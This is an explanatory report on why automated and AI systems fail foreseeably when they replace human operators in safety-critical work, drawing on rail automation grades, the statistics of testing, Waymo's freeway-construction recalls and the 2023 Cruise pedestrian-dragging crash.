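# Foreseeable failures when AI replaces human operators in safety-critical work

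## What operators do, and what changes when they are removed

An operation is safety-critical if a mistake or breakdown in it can kill or injure people. Examples include driving a train, processing flight plans, watching a patient's vital signs and dispatching ambulances. Traditionally, each of these jobs has had an operator, a person who controls the system or who watches it and can intervene while it runs. Organisations have given more and more of this work to automatic systems, at first conventional software and more recently artificial intelligence. Many have reduced oversight at the same time, by employing fewer operators or giving them less time, information, training or authority to intervene.

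An automatic system may do the routine task as well as the person did, or better. The difficulty is the rest of the job, which is easy to overlook because most of it is unwritten. Finnish researchers studied train drivers' work when Helsinki planned to fully automate its metro in 2014, with computers driving the trains and staff watching from a control room. *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010) used 12 interviews and four field observations, and *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) gave a fuller account based on three connected studies. The researchers found that drivers anticipate and interpret events around the train and carry information between the people who keep the metro running. They concluded that a driverless system that ignored these roles could give worse service and raise safety issues. The sample was small and the metro organisation had picked the participants,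 so the studies are better evidence of what drivers do than of how much harm their absence would cause.

### The jobs besides the routine task

Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, give a much longer list of train drivers' tasks, from testing the brakes to collecting lost luggage. A researcher recorded the work while riding in a passenger train on the Iron Ore Line in northern Sweden, and the drivers then checked the description. Apart from keeping to speed and stopping at stations, most of the work that matters for safety falls into five jobs.

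Operators notice when conditions change. A train driver feels a cracked rail as a jolt, sees sparks from a faulty overhead line, or spots a person walking near the track. Operators also improvise. When crushed autumn leaves coat the rails with a slippery film, drivers brake earlier and accelerate more gently. When snow blocks a switch, the driver climbs down and tries to clear it.

The crew also provide a second check on the equipment. Sensors confirm that the doors have locked, and a member of staff still looks along the platform for anyone the doors might trap. The train control system, in turn, brakes if the driver goes too fast. After an emergency stop, somebody has to restart the system, which on this line means talking to the traffic controller, getting clearance and following special instructions. On-board staff also put out small fires, give first aid, handle disruptive passengers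 and lead evacuations. People in other trades do similar work. Taxi drivers follow police officers' hand signals, and nurses can notice that a patient looks ill before any alarm sounds.

Britain's rail regulator asks railways to account for this work before they run trains with no staff on board. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024) list matters "indirectly addressed by the presence of a driver", among them track defects, severe weather and people's behaviour, and call for a substitute at least as good. Some substitutes are laborious. If an obstacle detector stops an unattended train, an authorised person must record the suspected cause, how staff resolved it and that it is safe to continue. If unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, a train without passengers must travel the whole line to check that it is clear before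 unattended running resumes.

### Four ways to reduce oversight

Organisations reduce oversight in four ways, which often occur together:

- They leave nobody on site. An unattended metro train carries passengers and no staff.
- They assign fewer people to each machine. One person in a control room answers calls from dozens of driverless taxis, each of which would once have had its own driver.
- They keep people but take away their time or authority. A hospital has a radiologist approve an AI system's readings faster than anyone could examine the scans.
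- They keep people who lack training or information. A driver stays in the cab but drives by hand so rarely that the skill fades.

A cut in headcount is easier to see from outside than a loss of time, authority or training. An organisation can truthfully report that a human reviews every decision even when the review achieves little. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "fictional human oversight". They propose measuring it by how long reviewers spend on each case, how many deliberately planted errors they catch, and how often they override the system. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common the problem is.

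*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate work by people who monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. To intervene, a person must understand enough to recognise that action is necessary and have enough control to take it. A person who lacks either is responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so. Even people with enough understanding and control are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook evidence against it.

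### The railway grades of automation

Railways have unusually precise terms for the transfer of responsibility from person to machine. An international standard sets out grades of automation (GoA), from GoA1, in which a driver drives the train, to GoA4, in which the train runs unattended. There is also a GoA0, for trains that a driver runs purely by sight. *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023), from EUG, a users' group for Europe's common signalling system, determines the grade by who is responsible for each function. The table below condenses the one in that document.

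| Function | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on board | Driver | Driver | Attendant | Nobody competent to operate the train |
| Keeping trains apart | Signalling | Signalling | Signalling | Signalling |
| Driving between stations | Driver | System | System | System |
| Avoiding obstacles and people on the track | Driver | Driver | System | System |
| Controlling the doors | Staff | Staff and system | Staff and system | System |
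| Handling emergencies | Staff and system | Staff and system | Staff and system | System |

At GoA2 the software accelerates and brakes, and the driver stays in the cab to watch. Dressler and colleagues expect this to expose drivers to boredom, fatigue and fading skills. They also report a simulation in the Netherlands in which traffic controllers' workload rose because information from the automatic trains did not fit the controllers' existing software and procedures.

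A driver can remain responsible for a task that a machine performs. The British regulator's version of the table, for example, still assigns acceleration and braking at GoA2 to staff, with a note that technical systems may carry them out.

The largest step for safety is from GoA2 to GoA3, when there is no longer a driver at the front of the train watching the track. To specify the higher grades for main lines, Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, had to add two components to the GoA2 design. One emulates the driver's perception and the other emulates what the driver does in an incident. Together they cover much of what GoA2 left to the driver. They are also the less settled part of the technology. The EUG principles contain requirements that the participating railways had agreed for GoA1 and GoA2, but include GoA3 and GoA4 only for information.

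People still have a role at the highest grades of automation. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich, in *Automation in Railway*, describe a new job, the remote train operator, that appears once the cab is empty. At GoA4, the British table allows for control-room staff to handle emergencies, while EUG's table lists only technical systems. If a member of staff starts driving a GoA3 or GoA4 train, its grade falls to GoA2 or GoA1, which only works if a competent person can reach the controls. For a failed unattended train, the Office of Rail and Road lists three means of recovery: an authorised person drives it from a console on board, a qualified operator drives it remotely, or another train retrieves it.

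Metros run unattended trains in Vancouver, Dubai and other cities. This is possible partly because railways simplify the train's surroundings. The British principles provide for barriers at platform edges, generally keep track workers away from unattended trains, and forbid unattended running when staff know that a person is on the track. Few of these measures are possible on a city street. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, takes a further precaution. Its designers made it capable of unattended running, but it nominally operates at GoA3, with an attendant on board.

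### When the system cannot continue

Much of the vocabulary for what happens when a driverless car's trip stops being routine comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the familiar levels 0 to 5 of driving automation.

A system's operating conditions are the surroundings, inputs and loads it meets in use, such as weather, road works or a power cut. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the maker says it is meant to work. One of SAE's examples is a feature for low-speed traffic on freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. The domain only states the maker's intent, so somebody or something has to notice when the car has left it. At levels 1 and 2, the driver does this. From level 3 upwards, the system determines when a change in conditions is serious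 enough to matter, which takes over the first of the operator's extra jobs. For instance, a short stretch of faded lane markings may be tolerable when a long one is not.

The fallback is what the system does when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping or prompting a person to help. At level 3, the system alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person takes over. At level 4, it must perform the fallback itself. In SAE's example, a car with a failed system turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. SAE treats driving and performing the fallback as separate abilities, so a system that can do all the driving within its domain may still be unable to perform the fallback.

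The parked car has reached a minimal risk condition, the state a fallback aims for. This usually means the vehicle has stopped out of traffic, but SAE's definition requires only "a stable, stopped condition" and accepts a stop in the vehicle's current path of travel. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous, and the ambiguity has carried over into lawmaking. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), a comment on the draft, had observed that the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe stopping place. Under that wording, a car could block a fire station and still count as having completed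 its fallback.

A stuck car can also request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere guides it without steering it directly. For example, if the car meets unannounced road works, the person sends it a new path around them, and the car drives that path itself. If the person takes over the steering and braking, SAE calls it remote driving.

All of these arrangements are weakest against a common-cause failure, in which one event disables or overloads many units, or a system and its backup, at once. Suppose a system and its backup each fail on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day once in a million days. If a power cut also disables both once in ten thousand days, they fail together about a hundred times as often. The consequences also depend on staffing. EUG gives a separate row to failures that affect every automatic train in an area. Up to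 GoA3, a driver or attendant on each train can help deal with them, but at GoA4 nobody is on board to help.

### What makes a failure foreseeable

A failure is foreseeable if at least one of three things was true before deployment:

- somebody had warned in writing of a failure of that kind;
- a similar event had already happened;
- a standard hazard analysis would have found the hazard.

In a hazard analysis, engineers go through a system's functions one at a time and ask what happens if each is missing, late or wrong in the conditions the system will meet. British railways must do a similar comprehensive risk assessment before moving to GoA2 or above, and it should consider how far a driver, an attendant or the system alone performs each basic function. Engineers often use the results in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated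 use in stated conditions.

If a railway removed its drivers and a train then slid past a platform on crushed leaves one wet October, the failure would meet all three criteria for foreseeability, though one would be enough. The regulator's principles already call for unattended trains to detect slippery rails and alert controllers, which is a written warning. Trains have also slid on leaves before, and an analyst working through the driver's tasks would have asked who was going to brake early in autumn.

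The test concerns the kind of failure, so nobody needs to have predicted the date or the station. Meeting the test does not establish negligence, since an organisation may have seen the hazard, weighed it and reasonably accepted it. The hazard analysis criterion is the most open to dispute because it depends on judging what engineers would have found, and hazards look more obvious in hindsight.

### Learned systems and older software

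Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions, and in safety-critical work they normally follow a specification, so testers can check the program against it. A learned system gets its behaviour from data. To build one that recognises pedestrians, engineers show it many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody has written a complete specification of what pedestrians look like in all clothing, postures and lighting, so testers have nothing equivalent to check the system against, and they cannot tell from the code which images the system will get wrong.

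Gaube and colleagues add that AI systems are probabilistic and opaque, and that their performance can drift over time. All this makes an attentive operator more useful but also makes the operator's work harder, because the machine's mistakes may follow no pattern a person could learn.

Many of the best-documented failures nonetheless involve conventional software. They are still a good guide to whether anyone will notice a failure, whether that person will have the time and authority to act, and whether anyone left on the staff will know how to restart the system, because none of that depends much on how the software came to behave as it did. They are a much poorer guide to how often a learned system will misread a scene. Gaube and colleagues similarly trace today's questions about oversight to decades of research in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, but argue that the scale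 and opacity of current AI raise new ones. The older cases may even understate the testing problem, because where engineers with a specification still missed an important condition, engineers without one have less reason to expect to catch it.

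## Why testing before deployment misses important conditions

Developers of a learned system have no complete specification to check it against, so they depend heavily on trial runs. They operate the system for many miles, hours or cases and count the failures. There are statistical limits to what such a count can prove, and they apply to conventional software too.

### What a clean record proves

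Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how bad the system could still be, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke. They set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

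p ≈ 3/n

Under the zero-failure bound, also known as the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on a system's failure probability is about 1% after 300 trials with no failures. The true probability may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation applied the bound to self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than human-driven ones, a developer would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

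Even a good car would probably not pass. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles and have none only 5% of the time. A car twice as safe would have none about 22% of the time. A single death raises the required distance to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

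Common harms are much easier to test for. Injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. A developer can drive that far before it carries any passengers. A company can now drive hundreds of millions of miles too, but only if it already has a large fleet in service. Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 170 million autonomous miles by June 2026, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026).

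Aviation sets a much stricter target, usually less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for a flight-critical function. Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, worked through the consequences for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. By the rule of three, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers at once.

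Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. The first is to record how the time between failures grows as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate the trend, but at such low failure rates this also takes impractically long. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the program and combine their outputs by vote. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Confirming that a particular set of versions is independent enough would take about as much testing as the voting was supposed to save.

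Flight software may well meet the target, but no feasible amount of testing can establish that it does. Engineers therefore have to get much of their confidence from other sources, such as a simple design or a proof that the code meets its specification. Such proofs are rarely possible for learned systems.

All these figures depend on the system staying the same during the test. Robotaxi developers update their software often, and strictly speaking each new version starts again from zero miles. In practice, developers also count the miles driven by earlier versions, assuming that the update made nothing worse.

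### Conditions the test never met

The zero-failure bound applies only to the mix of conditions encountered in the test. A million failure-free miles in sunny weather, for example, do not bound the failure rate in snow. A test may also miss some conditions entirely, and the chance of that is easy to calculate.

Suppose a condition occurs at random, on average r times per mile, where r is small. The chance of not meeting it in one mile is about 1 − r, so the chance of not meeting it in n miles is about (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e⁻ʳⁿ. Here rn is the average number of times a car would meet the condition in a test of n miles.

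If a car meets a hypothetical condition once per 10 million miles and the test covers 5 million miles, then rn is 0.5, and the chance that the test misses the condition is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. A deployed fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would cover the length of the test every nine days and meet the condition about every two and a half weeks. The table shows how this changes with the rarity of the condition.

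| How often a car meets the condition | Chance that a 5-million-mile test misses it | How often a fleet driving 4 million miles a week meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 100,000 miles | Practically zero | 40 times a week |
| Once per million miles | 0.7% | 4 times a week |
| Once per 10 million miles | 61% | Every two and a half weeks |
| Once per 100 million miles | 95% | About twice a year |

The problem is worse because roads have many rare conditions. If there are 100, each occurring on average once per 10 million miles, the test will miss about 61 of them. Although each of those 61 is rare, the fleet will encounter one of them about 24 times a week.

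Encountering a condition once in testing also doesn't show that cars handle it reliably. The developer needs about 30 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that cars mishandle it less than one time in ten. If the condition occurs once every 10 million miles, that takes about 300 million miles of driving.

Human drivers have not practised for such conditions either. Somebody who drives 13,000 miles a year would wait about 770 years, on average, to meet the one in the example. But human drivers differ, so the next driver may not repeat one person's mistake. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one gets a situation wrong, the others are likely to get it wrong too until somebody changes the program. Shared software also means that a single update can correct every car, while human drivers mostly learn one at a time. Whether sharing software is better overall depends on how much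 harm the first few encounters do and whether the update works.

Early road tests also differ from deployment because developers usually put a trained driver in the car, so the results reflect how the car and driver perform together. When the driver takes over before the car makes a mistake, engineers have to work out what the car would have done alone. Once deployed without the driver, the car must handle any problems the driver had been dealing with unnoticed.

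### Why a thousand cars can be one trial

The formulas above require independent trials, and cars in the same city are often not independent. For example, a power cut can turn off the traffic lights for many cars at once, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. If 1,000 driverless cars get through one such blackout without trouble, we can't put n = 1,000 into the rule of three and conclude that a car fails in a blackout at most 0.3% of the time, because all the cars faced the same blackout.

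The blackout was only one trial of the risk that the whole fleet fails together. It happened at one time of day, lasted for one period, and put one particular load on the mobile network and the remote staff. A different blackout might have overloaded them. The rule of three is too crude for a single trial, but the exact formula is 1 − p = 0.05, where p is the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure in the next blackout. That limit is 95%, so one success provides almost no information about the risk.

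The thousand cars met dark traffic lights at many different junctions, so they provide evidence of how well the software handles dark junctions. They provide much less evidence about anything the cars share, such as a data centre, a map, a control room or the road space needed to get past a stopped vehicle. Fleet size is also an operating condition, because ten test cars cannot block a district or overwhelm a control room, however many blackouts they drive through.

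### How an average hides a bad condition

A system's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in each condition, weighted by how much of its driving takes place in that condition. A rare condition has little weight, so the system can fail very often in it and still have a low overall rate.

Suppose human drivers crash twice per million miles on all roads, including in road works. A driverless car crashes once per million miles on ordinary roads but 200 times per million miles in road works, which make up one mile in a thousand of its driving. Its overall rate is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 200, or about 1.2 crashes per million miles. That is 40% lower than the human rate, even though the car crashes 100 times as often as human drivers in road works.

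Replacing human drivers with the car would reduce the total number of crashes, so a regulator interested only in that total might reasonably accept it. But different people are on the road in each condition, and passengers get most of the benefit while road workers bear a large part of the risk. The average also hides an obvious improvement, which is to keep the car out of road works until it can handle them. A car can therefore have a good overall crash record, like the one Waymo cites, and still have a serious weakness in one condition.

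How often each condition occurs can also differ between testing and deployment. If a company tests mainly on city streets and then opens freeway service, the average from its tests no longer describes the new driving. The same problem arises when a hospital buys a system tested on patients who are younger or healthier than its own.

### What simulation and staged tests add

In scenario testing, engineers recreate rare conditions on a closed track or in a simulator instead of waiting to meet them on the road. They can lay out cones across a lane, put a lorry next to them, and repeat the run at different speeds and in different lighting. They can also replay a real incident in a simulator to check whether the car would avoid it with new software. For a condition that occurs once per 10 million miles, an afternoon of simulation can provide more encounters than years of road testing.

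The first limitation is that somebody must have thought of the condition, or a car must have recorded it. If a simulator contains no power cuts, their rate r is zero, so the probability of missing them, exp(−rn), is 1 even after a billion simulated miles. Simulation therefore works well for studying known hazards in depth but poorly for discovering unknown ones, although random variation sometimes produces combinations that the engineers had not considered.

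Engineers also can't test every combination of conditions. A scene with just five features, each with 20 possible values, has 3.2 million versions. Engineers can concentrate on the dangerous versions, but they have to guess which ones those are.

The simulator may also be inaccurate. It has to imitate how rain scatters a laser beam, how an impatient driver reacts to a hesitant car, and how a police officer waves traffic through. If the imitation is tidier than reality, the car can pass in the simulator and fail on the street. People in the control room and at the roadside are especially hard to imitate, and driving simulations may leave them out.

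The share of test scenarios a self-driving car passes doesn't show how often it will fail on the road. A car that passes 99% of its scenarios might be very safe if the remaining 1% almost never occur, or dangerous if they occur daily. To work out the failure rate from the pass rate, the developer needs to know how common each scenario is, which requires a lot of real driving.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

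Waymo's driverless cars had many millions of miles of experience when the company began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Within six months, the cars were driving into closed construction zones.

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026. Five more did the same on 19 April. The roadworks were planned in advance. A Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

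On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones from the adjacent lane into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it began to behave erratically as it approached a merge. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 of the cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

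The recall meant a software update, since Waymo owned every car. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), the company called the problem "an area of improvement" and stressed that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified regulators proactively.

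The mistakes began again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites documents from the later recall, which list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. After the eighth incident, Waymo issued another update, intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

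California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV cited two recent events. Three cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers reports that the car on Interstate 280 briefly drove onto the shoulder.

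Accounts differ on the date of the Burlingame event. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* puts it on 5 November, a day before the update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, puts it in the previous week, which would fit the three entries on 9 November. Either way, the recall documents record three entries after the update.

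The order became public on 17 November. It applied only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. Rides on city streets continued. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Potter reports that the DMV gave no timetable.

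On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning people directing traffic by hand. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be Waymo's entire fleet. Waymo had already finished a software update for the hand-directed traffic problem on 6 November. It had no final remedy for closed lanes when Rivers wrote on 30 November, so the cars stayed off freeways.

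### What the first fixes covered

Each fix addressed part of the problem. The changes in April followed a failure to heed ramp closure signs at planned roadworks. A company can partly prevent such failures by routing cars around known closures, without improving the cars' perception. But rerouting offers little protection when a car is already on the freeway and the opening is a gap between two cones, as on 18 May.

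The June update was broader. According to the amended report filed with NHTSA, it improved recognition of construction zones, gave avoiding them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo again changed its procedures for planned closures and enabled more remote assistance for cars that had entered a zone. Cars still drove into coned-off lanes in November, even though Waymo had already tried to fix that problem.

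Waymo called the November events "largely isolated incidents" in a statement that Potter quotes, and said they caused no collisions or injuries. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributes the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances. TNW, however, had argued after the first recall that construction zones are "a daily feature of American freeways", so a service that cannot reliably detect them was not ready for freeways.

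Both descriptions can be partly right, because rare conditions can occur within a common one. The June filing attributes the entries on 18 May to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both. The second fault appears only when a closure and another hazard coincide. If, for illustration, a car passes a lane closure every 1,000 miles and one closure in 10,000 has another hazard in the wrong place, the car meets the combination on average once per 10 million miles. A 5-million-mile test would probably miss it, even though the test included 5,000 closures.

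The recall over hand signals is a similar case. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Officers direct traffic every day, but it is less common for one to disappear from view partway through. A human driver would normally remember the instruction and wait.

This helps explain the first failures but does not excuse them. A hazard analysis of freeway driving should obviously include lane closures and what the car should do when avoiding one danger means entering another. Even SAE's example of an operational design domain for a freeway feature excluded construction. The November entries were even easier to foresee, because thirteen cars had already driven into construction zones that spring.

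It is harder to say whether Waymo could have known in June that its fix was inadequate. The filing lists entries on three dates in roughly the first six months of freeway service, or one every two months. Counting dates is better than counting cars because cars on the road at the same time may have met the same closure. If the update had achieved nothing, the chance of no further entries in the 14 weeks from 25 June to 1 October would have been exp(−1.6), or about 20%. Even a summer with no entries would therefore have been weak evidence that the fix worked. Waymo would have needed about six months without an entry to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence.

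The calculation is rough because it treats the amount of freeway driving as constant, although Waymo restricted it for part of the spring, and because it ignores other kinds of evidence. For example, engineers could replay the 13 entries in simulation to check that the new software avoided them. That would be good evidence about those closures, but much weaker evidence about closures with a different layout.

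Another Waymo fix may have fallen short in the same way. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars in November after robotaxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Waymo had issued a software update for this in late 2025, but most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the update. Investigators want to determine whether it failed.

A restriction on where the cars may go is easier to verify than a change in how they perceive the road, because a car that never enters a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. The restriction also protects against combinations of conditions that nobody has thought of, though it makes the service less useful. Waymo restricted its cars in this way three times in 2026 and lifted the first two restrictions once it believed it had a remedy. Potter reports that during the third, Waymo has continued testing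 on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

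## When the automatic fallback creates the danger

When a driverless car meets a condition that testing missed, the people in and around it depend on its fallback. A fallback runs only after something has gone wrong, so it gets much less use than the ordinary driving functions. It can also cause harm, as in San Francisco in 2023, when a car moved when it should have stayed still. In Wuhan in 2026, many cars stopped in dangerous places.

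### The four stages of a fallback

A fallback has four stages: the system detects a problem, classifies it, chooses an action and carries the action out.

Detection fails if the system does not register the problem. For example, if a car does not recognise a construction zone, nothing triggers the fallback when it enters one. Classification can fail because engineers define the categories in advance, and the system may misclassify an event that fits none of them well.

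An automated system often chooses its action by looking up a rule. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, sorted faults into five "degraded states", each with its own response. The table condenses a version of this scheme from an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
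| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts driving or the fallback at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually, steering clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

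The more severe the fault, the sooner the car stops and the fewer places it can stop. At level 5 it stops in its lane, whether on a side street or a bridge. The response can therefore be wrong even when the system has detected and classified the fault correctly, because the rule may not suit the surroundings.

The fallback itself can also fail. Pulling over requires working sensors, an accurate map and a clear path, and the problem that triggered the fallback may have affected any of these.

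Each stage also relies on the one before. If each were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 4% of fallbacks would still go wrong at some stage. A driver on board can catch many of these errors by looking at the result. Without a driver, an error persists until another part of the software reacts to it or a person elsewhere intervenes.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The Cruise filing contains two reports the company commissioned after its worst crash. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines them into a single timeline and criticises both the car's design and the company's response.

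At 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light as a pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

The Cruise car sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before it hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent calculated that a command half a second earlier, just as she landed in the lane, would have avoided the collision, but it also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. Koopman was more critical, noting that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was still crossing its lane because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Almost two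 seconds before the Nissan hit her, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the Cruise software checked only for conflicts with its own car's path.

Then the fallback began.

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
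| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The car detected the collision but misclassified it. The software estimated where the impact had occurred from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the collision. At that moment the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

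The car therefore took the wrong action. After a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop, but after this side impact its rules required it to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the map showed the lane's edge incorrectly, so the software did not treat its position as a stopping place.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. After a collision, the software treated any object other than a motor vehicle as a possible person, so it did not need to identify the pedestrian to take precautions. However, its rules still allowed the car to move after a side impact with a possible person.

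A second, cruder fallback limited the harm. It checked wheel speed and did not detect pedestrians, but it stopped the car when the much more elaborate collision software had not. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues that the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet looking for a place to pull over. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

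Exponent's comparison with a human driver is less favourable to the car at this stage. An alert driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, so the company had never seen this fallback happen on the road with an injured person nearby. Koopman quotes staff who called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical". The failure was foreseeable even though the exact sequence was unusual. A car that moves after hitting something may have a person underneath, and anyone doing a standard hazard analysis of the pull-over would have considered that case.

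### What the remote staff could see

Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona. If they connected five seconds after the impact, the car moved for less than four seconds more. Drivers typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to Exponent's report. Even if the staff had been able to stop the car remotely, they were watching slightly delayed video and would have had only a second or two to act. The car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before pulling over, which was too short for anyone to approve or forbid the maneuver.

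Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw. According to notes from Cruise's interviews the following week, one worker saw the pedestrian land on the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them.

Whatever the remote team saw, little of it reached the people managing the response. Cruise first rated the crash as minor because the team had described it as a minor collision. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the impact. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's communication link to tell the remote staff to keep the car still.

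Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance before moving, and that it not move at all until everyone nearby has been located, including anyone underneath it. He also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, since a safety driver could have prevented the dragging.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise engineering director told colleagues that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees had this information before the company briefed officials later that morning. The company planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then wait for questions.

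According to Cruise staff, internet problems disrupted the video in the briefings for the mayor's office, the federal regulator NHTSA and California's DMV. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV says the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably at least tried to play the whole video, but a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video that afternoon, and Cruise sent NHTSA a copy.

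The company meanwhile kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. Its engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

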